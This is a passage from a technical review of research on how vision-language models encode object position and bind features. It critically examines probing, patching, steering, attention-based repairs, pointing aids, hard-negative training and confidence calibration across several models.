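Cui and colleagues then trained probes on the visual tokens as they enter the backbone. A linear probe classified an object's position as left, middle or right almost perfectly from the object's tokens. It also made clear predictions on empty background. It classified patches above and below the left square as "left", so the predictions formed vertical stripes.

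Each patch's own position explains much of the pattern more simply than Cui and colleagues' suggestion that background patches encode the order of nearby objects. Gemma 3's encoder adds a position code to each patch at the start. The stripes were already there before the first attention layer, when a background patch can't contain anything about the squares, so the probe must have been reading the patch's own column. Qwen2-VL's encoder adds no such code, and its stripes formed over the first five to ten layers.

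Another test shows that the encoder also represents order. Cui and colleagues shifted the row of squares left or right, so that one place held the rightmost square in some pictures and the leftmost in others. A probe using only a patch's place would get four of the six squares right and the other two right half the time, for an accuracy of about 83%. Gemma's probe scored 81% at the first layer. By layer 10 it scored 99%, as did Qwen2-VL's. A probe trained on one of the two layouts mostly failed on the other, so the encoders represent both an object's place in the picture and its place among the other objects.

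### Swapping objects and swapping strips

To test whether the backbone uses this signal, Cui and colleagues took a second picture with the outer squares swapped, so that blue was on the left and red on the right. They replaced the tokens of the red square in the first picture with those of the red square in the second, and did the same for blue. The colours stayed in place, but each swapped square now carried the encoder's signal for the opposite side.

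Swapping only the squares' own tokens didn't reliably change the answer. Swapping the whole strips containing the squares changed Qwen2-VL-7B's answer from "red" to "blue". The strip swap worked on the tokens entering the backbone and at any layer up to about 24. The red tokens were still on the left in the token sequence, so the model was following the encoder's signal rather than the token order.

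The two swaps differ a lot in size. In Qwen2-VL, each square covers 2 × 2 tokens of a 12 × 12 grid, and each strip is four tokens wide. Two full-height strips contain 96 of the 144 tokens, while two squares contain 8. The result shows that the squares' tokens aren't enough, but it doesn't show how much of the background matters. Swapping the background without the squares, or swapping only a narrow border around them, would help answer that.

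The pattern also has exceptions. With objects in a column, swapping the encoder's output had no effect on Gemma. In Pixtral-12B, the strip swap worked only in layers 8–17 of the backbone, so that model seems to construct the order itself. Cui and colleagues suggest this may explain why Pixtral scored only 55% on the squares. But Pixtral scored 90% on their photograph test, far above Gemma and Qwen2-VL-2B, so a model can evidently locate objects well without relying on the encoder in this way.

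### Removing the encoder's signal

If the encoder is the main source of position information, removing that information from its output should make the answers less accurate. To test this, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with tokens from the same square shown alone in the middle of a picture, and replaced the background tokens with those from an empty picture. The table shows accuracy before and after these replacements.

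| Model | Squares | Coloured shapes | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

Cui and colleagues compare the results with a chance level of 33% and conclude that the backbone partly compensates. However, the question always names the middle object, so a model that avoids repeating it would be right half the time. Scores of about 60% are little evidence of compensation when compared with 50%.

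The patching evidence is better. With the encoder's signal removed, swapping only the squares' tokens in layers 11–20 changed the answer. The backbone must have built its own order signal on those tokens, presumably from their places in the sequence. This signal mostly represented relative order. But the test used only cases that the model still answered correctly without the encoder's signal, which sometimes left few pairs to test.

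It is also unclear how much the backbone does this in an intact model. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that models can switch to another route when researchers block the usual one. Removing a component can therefore show what a model is able to do rather than what it normally does.

### Why editing object patches worked elsewhere

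Cui and colleagues' result seems to conflict with one from Assouel and colleagues, who changed a model's answers by editing only the object patches and concluded that position IDs are localised in those patches. Both groups tested Qwen2-VL-7B, so a difference between models can't explain the apparent conflict.

| | Assouel and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they edited | The attention keys of two objects' patches | The whole vectors of two objects' patches |
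| Layers | 21–28 together | The backbone's input, or one layer at a time |
| Question | The colour of a named shape | The colour of the square beside a named one |
| Result | The other object's colour, 93–99% of the time | No reliable change |

A key affects only how strongly attention heads draw on a patch. By layer 21 the model has usually selected a position, so editing the keys diverts the last step, finding the patches at that position. Editing the keys in all the later layers also keeps those layers from using the original keys. By contrast, after a whole-vector swap at one layer, later layers can update the object's vectors using surrounding patches that still carry the old position. This could undo the swap, though neither group tested it.

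The size of the edit may matter too. In the published version, Assouel and colleagues added twice the average difference between two positions, while a swap inserts a vector of natural size. But in their 2025 version they didn't double the difference and the edit still worked, so size can't be the whole explanation.

The questions also differ, which affects what a swap should do. Suppose the model has to find the colour of the triangle, and a swap gives the triangle's patches the signal for "right" from the start. The model would find the triangle on the right, look for the colour on the right, and return to the same patches, so its answer would not change. Assouel and colleagues avoided this by editing only the keys, and only after the model had found the shape. In their 2025 version, editing the values in layers 5–15, which carry the position into the text, also had an effect. In Cui and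 colleagues' question, the word "left" already specifies the side, so a complete swap should change the answer.

Both results can therefore be right. Object patches carry position information that the model uses to fetch features, and the surrounding patches carry enough of it to preserve the answer when only the objects' vectors change. Two other results fit this explanation. Object patches were sufficient once Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's signal from the background, and Saravanan and colleagues' edits worked best with a border around each object. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that position is stored only in the object patches. Editing only the keys in Cui and colleagues' pictures, first for the objects and then for the background, would test this directly.

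### Position attached to words

Kang and colleagues found location vectors in a third place, the words of the question. To trace how position gets there, they asked questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" about a photograph and its mirror image, then copied vectors from the mirrored run into the original one. Copying the vectors for the image tokens in early layers changed the answer, as did copying those for all the text tokens in later layers. Copying only the vectors for the object words changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers, so the position seems to pass through those words.

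To isolate the signal, they placed computer-rendered objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the vector φ at the object's name. The location vector for cell (i, j) is

Δ(i, j) = average over objects of [φ(object at i, j) − average of φ over all cells].

The subtraction removes most of what the vector contains about the object itself. The 16 location vectors formed an approximate grid when plotted along a horizontal and a vertical direction. The grid has no separate direction for depth. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving an object's vector vertically changed answers about "in front" and "behind" as well as "above" and "below".

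These results probably differ from Cui and colleagues' because the questions differ. When a question names both the dog and the cat, each word can carry a location. When the question is "What colour is to the left of green?", no word stands for the missing square, so the last position has to get the answer from the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues found both routes, one directly from the image tokens and one through the text, and found that the task, the data and the prompt affect which one a model uses.

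Kang and colleagues found evidence in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 11B that wrong location vectors cause some errors. When these models answered wrongly, the vectors tended not to match the true layout. The later layers therefore seem to have used the location they received, and the fault probably arose earlier.

They then blurred either the object or other parts of the photograph. LLaVA's wrong answers depended more on other regions than its right answers did, and Kang and colleagues attribute this to its vision encoder failing to detect the object. But the result would be the same if the backbone retrieved information from the wrong object, so the blurring test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Llama's right and wrong answers showed no such difference, which they attribute to a problem in combining image and text. They call these conclusions preliminary.

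### Strengthening the signal in photographs

If the encoder represents the layout but the signal is too weak, strengthening it should correct some errors. Cui and colleagues tested this on COCO-spatial, a set of ordinary photographs with questions such as "Is the dog to the left or to the right of the newspaper?" A model had to answer each question correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

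They took the directions that their position probes had learned and added them to the visual tokens:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is a token, v is a probe direction and α is the strength, from 1 to 15. They changed every visual token and used all the directions for that axis, so the edit contained no information about where the objects were or which answer was right.

Choosing the best strength for each question corrected 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 9.6% and 13.1% for random directions. These figures are upper limits on what the method could achieve, because the researchers needed the correct answer to choose the strength. The last row below pools the horizontal and vertical questions in a stricter test, where the researchers chose the strength on some failures and applied it to others.

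| How they chose the strength | Gemma: probe | Gemma: random | Qwen: probe | Qwen: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each question | 40.2% | 9.6% | 54.5% | 13.1% |
| Best single value | 26.8% | 7.7% | 42.6% | 13.1% |
| Single value chosen on other failures | 24% | 11% | 35% | 17% |

In the strictest test, the probe directions still did about twice as well as random ones, but that test covers only 62 failures for Gemma and 52 for Qwen. On Gemma's horizontal questions there was almost no difference: the probe directions corrected 9 of 41 failures and random directions corrected 7. The probe directions did much better on composite pictures of household objects, where they corrected 58% of Gemma's held-out failures and random directions corrected 13%.

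The edit needs to correct failures without changing right answers. When Cui and colleagues applied it at a strength of 6 to every question, Qwen's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because the edit corrected 23% of Gemma's failures but made 19% of its right answers wrong. A general push towards one of the two answers could produce much the same result as Gemma's, so the evidence from Qwen is considerably better.

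At this strength, accuracy fell by at most 5 points on seven benchmarks that don't test spatial relations. A strength of 3 kept the losses within 2 points and preserved about three quarters of the corrections. At a strength of 13, Qwen lost 16 points on one benchmark, so some of the strengths allowed in the question-by-question search would lower accuracy too much for general use.

Cui and colleagues also told the models to reason step by step, and concluded that this is no substitute for strengthening the signal. Reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy more, to 75.2%, but it also made 18% of the right answers wrong, compared with 6% with the strengthened signal. Gemma's accuracy fell to 46.4%. Its reasoning often described the layout correctly but gave the relation for the wrong object, which is a binding error in the text. In one case it wrote that the giraffe was clearly above the bird, then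 answered "above" when the question was about the bird.

Larger models rarely fail this test. Qwen2-VL-7B answered 96% of its questions correctly, with 11 failures, and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 99% correctly, with 6 failures. Strengthening the signal corrected 3 of the 11 failures and 4 of the 6, while random directions corrected none.

### Attention to the wrong place

A clear position signal won't help if the model attends to the wrong part of the image. In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in LLaVA-1.5. Image tokens made up about 90% of the model's input but received only about 10% of its attention. Increasing attention to the whole image didn't improve accuracy, so they looked at which parts of the image the model attended to.

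They compared the model's attention with boxes that an object detector had drawn around the relevant objects. In the middle layers, the overlap between the two separated right answers from wrong ones very well. At layer 17, a randomly chosen right answer had more overlap than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. In some wrong answers, the model attended too little to the correct object, and in others it attended to an irrelevant one.

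The 95% may overstate the link. These pictures show a small object to the left of, to the right of, on or under a large one, and LLaVA did much better on "left" and "right". Side-by-side objects may also produce a different overlap from stacked ones, whatever the model answers. Comparing correct and incorrect answers within each relation would be a fairer test.

Chen and colleagues also changed the attention directly, using a method called AdaptVis. When the model's answer has a high probability, AdaptVis multiplies the attention scores for image tokens by a number above one, which concentrates attention where it was already strongest. When the probability is low, it multiplies them by a number below one, which spreads attention out. On these staged pictures, accuracy rose from 60% to 85% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 48% to 98% for LLaVA-1.6. On COCO photographs with two objects, LLaVA-1.5 gained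 less than two points.

The large gains show that the distribution of attention affects the answer, though Chen and colleagues had to tune the settings separately for each set of pictures. The gains are weaker evidence that the model had attended to the wrong object. Most of the improvement on staged pictures came from spreading attention out, which also gives more weight to the background. If background patches carry position information, as Cui and colleagues' swaps suggest, spreading attention out could help even when the model was already attending to the right objects.

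Position information could be present in the model but have too little influence on the answer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that visual tokens can have such large magnitudes that they drown out the position information, and reports that normalising them improves spatial answers. *Attention in Space* (2026) finds that few attention heads specialise in spatial tasks, and that emphasising those heads raises accuracy.

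### Had the model "seen" the layout?

Cui and colleagues' edit gives better evidence on this question than the earlier patches that supplied the correct position or count. It uses a single strength chosen on other questions, so it doesn't specify whether the dog is on the left. If it corrects both "left" and "right" answers without spoiling others, the visual tokens must already have contained the layout. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the probe directions corrected about 17 percentage points more of the held-out failures than random directions did. This suggests that in perhaps one failure in six, the encoder had represented the layout but the backbone had not used it properly.

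This estimate is rough, because the encoder may also have captured the layout in the other failures and the edit may have been too crude to correct them. As written, the formula adds the same vector to every visual token, so the edit doesn't directly increase the difference between left and right. It may work by changing how later layers process the tokens. In one test on Qwen, directions learned from horizontal layouts corrected 33% of the vertical failures, almost as many as directions learned from vertical layouts (35%). Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shared code for order, but the result would also fit an edit that makes the backbone rely more on position in general.

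A corrected answer also doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have swapped the positions of the dog and the newspaper, answered for the newspaper instead of the dog, or located both correctly and chosen the wrong word. Researchers could help separate these cases by taking only the photographs that the model got wrong and reading both objects' positions from the visual tokens and from the objects' names in the question.

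## What repairs reveal about the cause

A repair can also test an explanation. If faulty binding causes the errors, helping a model handle objects one at a time should remove more errors in scenes where objects share colours and shapes than in scenes where they don't.

The fair measure of a repair's effect is the share of errors it removes. Suppose a repair raises accuracy from 60% to 80% when objects share features, and from 95% to 97.5% when they don't. The first gain is eight times as large, but the repair removed half of the errors in both cases, so the larger gain doesn't suggest that shared features caused the errors.

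A gain can also have causes unrelated to binding, and each of them needs its own control:

| Other possible cause of the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| The model writes more before it answers, so it does more computation | The same amount of text without useful content, or with its parts in another order |
| Each object covers more pixels | Enlarging the whole picture, or removing the other objects without enlarging the target |
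| The model has practised the answer format | Training on other questions in the same format |
| The model has learned to answer from the wording | Replacing the picture with a plain grey one |
| The aid helps the model keep its place in a list | Keeping the division into parts but removing the numbering |

### Why pointing might help

Pointing means writing down an object's coordinates before describing it. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (May 2026), Haputhanthri and colleagues asked why this helps. They first checked whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a compositional code, the kind that should cause interference. They showed it one letter at a time, in four colours and four shapes, at 81 places in the picture, and averaged the vectors for each of the 16 combinations of colour and shape. A compositional code should make a green T somewhat similar to a red T and a green L, while a conjunctive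 code should make it no closer to them than to a red L. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

The 0.63 isn't evidence that the code is partly conjunctive, because a purely compositional code would give the same figure. The two ideal patterns correlate at 0.63 with each other if identical combinations count as 1, those sharing one feature as ½ and the rest as 0. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 0.62 and 0.46 for Gemma-3-12B, where neither pattern fits very well.

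They then measured attention in search scenes with 50 letters. One was the target, and the rest were split about equally between letters that shared its colour, its shape or neither. Before training, letters that shared a feature with the target drew most of the attention. After training to point, the model attended more to the target and much less to the others. The interference theory predicts this change, but the figures are averages over all images, so they don't show that the model went wrong on the images where the other letters drew the most attention.

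### The heads that move from object to object

Haputhanthri and colleagues examined attention inside Molmo-7B, an open model that its developers had already trained to point, while it pointed to objects. The training didn't specify where the model should attend, but as it wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on the object at those coordinates, most closely in layer 19.

To test whether this attention determines the coordinates, they took the attention pattern from one point in the list and inserted it at another. The effect was again largest at layer 19, where it came from a small set of attention heads they call search heads. They found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy fell substantially when they stopped these heads from attending to the picture, but changed little when they blocked randomly chosen heads. Assouel and colleagues did not make this comparison with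 random heads when they disabled heads in their counting experiment.

The swaps also show how the model tracks its position in the list. When the inserted pattern came from a later object, the model continued from that object and skipped those in between. When the pattern came from an earlier object, the model returned to where it had been instead of continuing from the earlier object. A slip forwards can therefore lose several objects, while a slip backwards should add only one. Such slips could cause miscounting even when the model doesn't mix up colours and shapes.

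### Pointing before answering

The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two ways. One version learned to answer directly, and the other learned to list each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. The counting scenes in training held at most ten objects. On scenes with 11 to 15, the version that listed objects still did well, while the direct-answer version fell to 0%.

That contrast is less informative than it looks. The direct-answer model was trained only on answers up to ten, so it may have learned not to give higher ones, much as the model trained on Go boards rarely gave a count above the largest in its training pictures. The pointing model numbered the objects as it listed them, so it only had to copy the last number. It also learned from far more information. A ten-object scene gave it ten positions, ten shapes and ten colours, while the direct-answer model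 received a single number.

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained several more versions that address much of this. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before the total, which adds computation but no content. In another, it numbered and described the objects but wrote dots in place of the coordinates. In a third, it wrote the same coordinates and descriptions but put each description before its coordinates. Writing the coordinates first worked better than all of these.

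The third version is the best control because it has the same labels, numbering and length, so extra computation and practice at naming shapes can't explain why the order matters. A likely reason is that writing the coordinates first directs attention to one object before the model has to name its features.

The search results fit less well with the claim that models need to go through objects one at a time. Both versions trained on scenes with a single target among 49 other letters, and both were almost perfect when tested with one target, even though the test targets were combinations that had not been targets in training. So the direct-answer model apparently learned to detect new combinations of colour and shape without listing anything. It failed only when the picture contained several copies of the target, which should have made the search easier. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude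 that it had exploited regularities in the training scenes. For example, it may have learned to look for one letter unlike all the others. But that letter shared its colour with some letters and its shape with others, so finding it would still seem to require binding.

Their abstract states that pointing "eliminates binding errors", which goes beyond these results. The experiments measured accuracy on totals and yes-or-no answers, which do not show whether a wrong answer came from another object. The lists that the pointing model wrote could show this. A correct position with the right shape but a neighbour's colour would be a pairing error, while a correct position with a neighbour's colour and shape would probably be a selection error. The experiments also did not compare scenes with many and few shared features in the way the theory calls for. The counting scenes had medium or high diversity,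 and pointing worked in both.

The method also worked less well on photographs. After training on 21,699 photographs with up to ten objects each, the pointing model again counted larger groups better than the direct-answer model, but both had trouble even with ten or fewer objects. For the artificial scenes, a program could generate perfect lists of coordinates for training. Haputhanthri and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely to be feasible for a wide range of tasks, and suggest looking for a way to teach the skill by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without supplying the steps.

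### Lines drawn on the picture

A much simpler aid is to divide the picture into parts. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four rows and told the model to scan them in order. In flat search scenes with 20 to 50 letters, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.48 to 0.73 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.34 to 0.66.

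These scores are harmonic means of accuracy on images with a target and accuracy on images without one, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. A model that finds 14% of the targets and never reports a false one scores 0.25. The lines may therefore have helped mainly by making models miss fewer targets. As in the earlier search experiments, a missed target is poor evidence of misbinding. Listing the letters first doesn't explain the gain, though, because the prompts with and without lines both included an instruction to describe each letter.

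The counting results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B have an odd pattern:

| Objects in the flat scene | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without lines | 18% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 14% |
| With lines | 41% | 45% | 13% | 59% | 10% | 77% |

With the lines, the model's average rose from 6% to 41%, but it did far better on 12, 16 and 20 objects than on 14 and 18. Some of the gain may therefore come from guessing the same number for each of the four rows, which always gives a multiple of four. GPT-4o's average rose from 12% to 39%, and its results show no such pattern.

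Izadi and colleagues also varied the aid itself, using GPT-4o:

| Aid | Counting accuracy | Search score | Errors per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.48 | 1.81 |
| Numbered rows | 32% | 0.73 | 1.61 |
| Rows without numbers | 19% | 0.70 | 1.71 |
| Columns | 17% | 0.76 | 2.00 |
| Grid | 17% | 0.72 | 2.43 |

Removing the numbers eliminated most of the gain in counting but hardly any of the gain in search. The numbers probably help the model keep subtotals, which has little to do with interference between objects. The grid results also don't fit the interference explanation well. Grid cells hold fewer objects than rows, so the grid should reduce interference further, yet it didn't improve counting and made descriptions worse. The explanation fits search better, since every kind of division helped there.

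On photographs, the lines changed counting accuracy by −2 to +6 points. On 200 questions about where objects were, three models gained 8 or 9 points and Qwen2.5-VL lost 3.

### Symbols as labels

In *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) replaced the row numbers with symbols such as & and #, and used the same symbols in the prompt. They propose that this gives the objects in a row a shared internal label, which they call a grounding ID. It would work like the object tags described earlier, except that the user supplies the tag.

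In one experiment, researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL pictures of four rows, each with one symbol and one object. They took the vectors for the patches of an object in the @ row of one picture and inserted them, at every layer, into the & row of another. When they asked what was in row @, the model named the transplanted object, although it was now beside the &. Across all swaps, 98% of the answers paired the object with the symbol beside it in its original picture, and 2% paired it with the symbol beside it in the new one.

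An object's patches could also carry its original row, and the model might have used that instead of the symbol. A second version of the experiment makes this unlikely. The receiving picture had entirely different symbols, so nothing in it showed which row "&" meant, but the model still named the right object 86% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The patches evidently carry something specific to the symbol. Swapping them probably worked so well here because the researchers replaced the vectors at every layer, which leaves later layers little chance to restore the original information from the background.

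This is good evidence about how the aid works, but it doesn't show that models make errors on ordinary pictures because such labels are missing or blurred. The improvement in scene descriptions also has a simpler explanation. In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, precision (the share of listed objects that were correct) rose from 18% to 67% in the most crowded scenes, while recall (the share of the scene's objects that the model listed) rose only from 47% to 50%.

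Dividing recall by precision gives the number of objects the model listed for each object in the scene. This ratio fell from 2.6 without the symbols to 0.75 with them. Without the symbols, the model must have repeated itself or gone beyond the 35 combinations of colour and shape that the pictures could contain. The symbols mostly stopped the model from listing too many objects, and barely increased the number it described correctly.

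Combining text and drawing worked better than using either alone. Using the symbols only in the prompt raised precision to 32% in the same scenes, and drawing them only on the picture raised it to 40%. A longer prompt alone therefore can't explain the result.

Hasani and colleagues also tested whether a grid improved captions of ordinary photographs. With the grid, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.5% to 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 29% to 28.5% for GPT-4o. That measure counts only mentions of absent objects, so the result provides little evidence about binding in photographs.

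### Reasoning and zooming

Models that reason before answering can go through objects one at a time without lines or special training. This helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Wick's search test, though Claude Opus 4.8 did just as well with hardly any written reasoning.

Reasoning in words is not always enough for weaker models. On all four of Izadi and colleagues' tasks, telling GPT-4o to think step by step helped less than drawing lines. In the same study, Mulberry, a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained to reason about images, counted 15% of the flat scenes correctly. The ordinary model with lines counted 41% correctly, though guessed multiples of four may have inflated that figure. OpenVLThinker, another version trained to reason, did better than the ordinary model with lines at counting in rendered scenes and at judging positions in flat ones.

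In another experiment, GPT-4o described coloured squares row by row. It did better when the picture contained the lines than when it was prompted to imagine four equal sections. A model that misjudges where a row ends can omit a square or list it twice, so some of this gain may come from clearer row boundaries.

Some recent models can also crop and enlarge part of a picture while they reason. Zooming removes rival objects, gives the target more pixels and adds a step of computation, so it is especially hard to tell which change caused a gain. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing the zoomed picture with two others: one with the rivals covered and the target at its original size, and one with the whole scene enlarged. The cropping and blurring tests described earlier suggest that removing rivals and adding pixels would help strong models little on simple questions, though they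 might help more with small text and distant objects.

### Training on near-miss answers

Researchers can train a model to reject answers that are almost right, known as hard negatives, instead of changing how it goes through a picture. In November 2026, Chodavarapu examined what models learn from this training. He separates false claims that an object is present from four other kinds of error: wrong attributes, wrong positions, wrong counts and wrong roles, such as trousers wearing a man. Each question about the last four has a near and a far wrong answer. For a position, the near answer is the opposite direction and the far answer is on a different axis. For a count, the near answer is off by one and the far answer is off by two.

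If models mix up which object is which, their errors about position should favor the opposite direction. LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose the opposite direction in 60 of its 85 errors about position, and Idefics2-8B in 55 of 86. This preference disappeared when a grey image replaced the photograph. But with a second wording of the prompt, Idefics2 chose the opposite direction in 66% of its errors without the photograph and 64% with it, so some of what looks like misbinding must come from the wording. The questions about roles did not test vision, since six models answered between 66% and 95% of a larger set correctly without the photograph.

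The training gives each answer a score s, the average log probability of its words. It raises the score of the correct answer, s⁺, and adds two penalties that depend on the wrong answers. One of them is

max(0, 0.5 − s⁺ + s⁻),

averaged over the two wrong answers' scores s⁻. If the correct answer scores −0.4 and a wrong one −0.6, the gap is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.3. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches 0.5. The other makes the three answers compete through a softmax.

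The first implementation mistakenly scored image placeholders, which made up about 97% of the scored positions. These placeholders are the same for every answer, so the scores hardly depended on which answer was correct. Training with this implementation cut LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on an independent counting test from 63% to 13%. Chodavarapu corrected the mistake and retrained three models, each with three random seeds.

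On questions like those in training, only LLaVA-NeXT clearly improved, from 53% to 60%. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 48.5% to 51.1% with the photograph, but from 39.2% to 44.6% without it, so its gains came more from the questions than from the pictures. The table shows accuracy on position questions from CV-Bench, an independent benchmark, averaged over both orders of the two options. Guessing would give 50%.

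| Model | Before training | All question types | Position questions only | Other types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

The last column controls for practice on the format. Answering three-option questions on other subjects explains little of LLaVA-NeXT's gain but nearly half of Idefics2's smaller gain. LLaVA-NeXT still scored close to 50% without the photograph, so its gain depends on the picture. Even training in which only "left" and "right" were ever correct answers raised its accuracy on "above" and "below" from 65% to 79%, about two thirds of the gain from training on all the directions.

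LLaVA-NeXT evidently learned something general about position. It may have learned to use information it already encoded, which the experiments that strengthened the position signal suggest is possible, or it may have learned to apply the relation to the right object. The improvement barely carried over to true-or-false statements about positions, where no model gained more than about three points.

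The hard negatives had no measurable effect. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% after training on the correct answers alone and 51.5% with both penalties, so the gains are weak evidence that contrasting a correct binding with a wrong one repairs binding. The training was meant to correct errors about how objects relate to each other, but it also made the model more likely to accept objects that weren't there. On the hardest part of POPE, where half of the correct answers are "yes", the share of questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered with "yes" rose from 43% to 62%.

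### A change in how a model retrieves

Buzeta and colleagues examined the internal workings of their model as well as measuring its gains. They suggest that training on images shifted the model from retrieving items by order to retrieving them by content, because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture and a rule such as "take the third item" stops working.

Image training also exposes a model to longer inputs, since a single picture can take up 196 tokens. To control for this, a text-only version was trained with meaningless filler tokens between the items. Its accuracy on text lists longer than those in training rose from 37% to 57.5%, nearly two thirds of the gain from images. Unlike the image-trained version, it still retrieved items mainly by order, but accuracy alone would have given little hint of this difference. Training with both images and filler gave 83.6%, so images add something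 that longer inputs don't.

Probes provided evidence that the model's retrieval method had changed. After image training, the vector for a shape in the list also contained the shape's colour, so the model had explicitly joined the two. In the text-only model, the vector mostly did not contain the colour. The shift was less consistent across the released Qwen models. The ratio of content-based to order-based retrieval rose from 1.82 in Qwen3 to 2.46 in Qwen3-VL, but only from 1.22 to 1.28 in the previous generation. Released models can also differ in ways other than image training.

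These results show that training can change how a model binds features, but each question identified a shape by its colour alone. Such a question has no single answer if two shapes share a colour, so the lists presumably avoided the repeated features that cause interference. Retrieval by content should be the more vulnerable method when features repeat, because every red object partly matches a request for the red square. The same training could therefore improve accuracy on long lists but reduce it in crowded scenes of similar objects. Repeating the text task with shared colours, and with questions that specify both colour and shape, would test this.

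## Whether the false statements are confident, and how to catch them

No published study seems to have measured models' confidence on errors traced to another object in the picture. Xu and colleagues, whose photographs make that tracing possible, report no confidence measure. The evidence comes from studies of other errors, or of all errors pooled.

These studies use two kinds of score. Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

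ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The other score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims to be 90% sure has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. It is well calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the errors.

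### The four senses of "confident"

Unhedged wording is the weakest evidence of confidence, because the test format often forces it. Xu and colleagues asked for short answers, and an answer like "blue" can't express doubt, whatever the model computed. Models that write out their reasoning do show hesitation. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's reasoning on visual math problems. But a user who reads only the final answer won't see them.

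The usefulness of answer-token probabilities varies a lot. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave its answers to 2,000 general questions about photographs a mean probability of 0.999, but only 55.6% were right, an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.44. The paper notes that very short answers may partly explain the gap.

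Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, reports much better results for Qwen2-VL-2B, which had to identify food in 100 photographs under each of 19 conditions. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.92 on clean photographs, but the model was 99% accurate on these, so the figure rests on a single error. Under strong glare, the model made about 13 errors and the AUROC was 0.91. In severe darkness, it made about 78 errors and the AUROC fell to 0.62. Token probability therefore seems useful in moderately difficult conditions, but it was poor in the one condition with many errors.

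Stated confidence did worse in the same study. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, even when accuracy fell to 22%, and its AUROC was usually close to 0.5, which is chance level.

To test what a model's stated confidence depends on, Yang and colleagues replaced the visual description in its reasoning with a different one, leaving the picture and the answer unchanged. Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons. The figure was 82–90% for a version trained for better calibration, following the method of *VL-Calibration* (2026). In that method, the model gives separate confidence ratings for what it saw and how it reasoned, and the two are combined.

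If a model describes the left car with the right car's colour, its stated confidence may therefore not fall. This could be reasonable if the model judged the answer directly from the picture, since a changed description would then not matter. It is harder to justify confidence that barely changes when the model itself expresses doubt, yet in 78.5% of cases Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence moved by no more than 0.02 after a sign of hesitation.

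Agreement across repeated answers looks more promising for models that reason. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning usually made answer probabilities less well calibrated, but improved the calibration of agreement in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset. One likely reason is that once a model has reasoned its way to "blue", it will almost certainly answer "blue", but it may reason differently on a fresh attempt.

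Repeated sampling also has limits. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it separated clear questions from questions that fit the picture badly, for example because of an ambiguous reference, with an AUROC of 0.80. This shows that it detects unclear questions, not that it detects wrong answers. When the researchers degraded clear inputs, changes in uncertainty scores of this kind were only weakly related to new errors.

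### Confidence by type of error

Vision-language models can give wrong counts with high confidence. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that token probability often exceeds 90% on wrong numbers. In its example, which *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) also uses, a model counts three baseball players as "Four" with a probability of 0.92. Both papers say that repeated sampling helps catch the error, because the model's answers vary between "Four" and "Three". Some variation is expected even at that probability, since ten independent samples would all say "Four" only 43% of the time.

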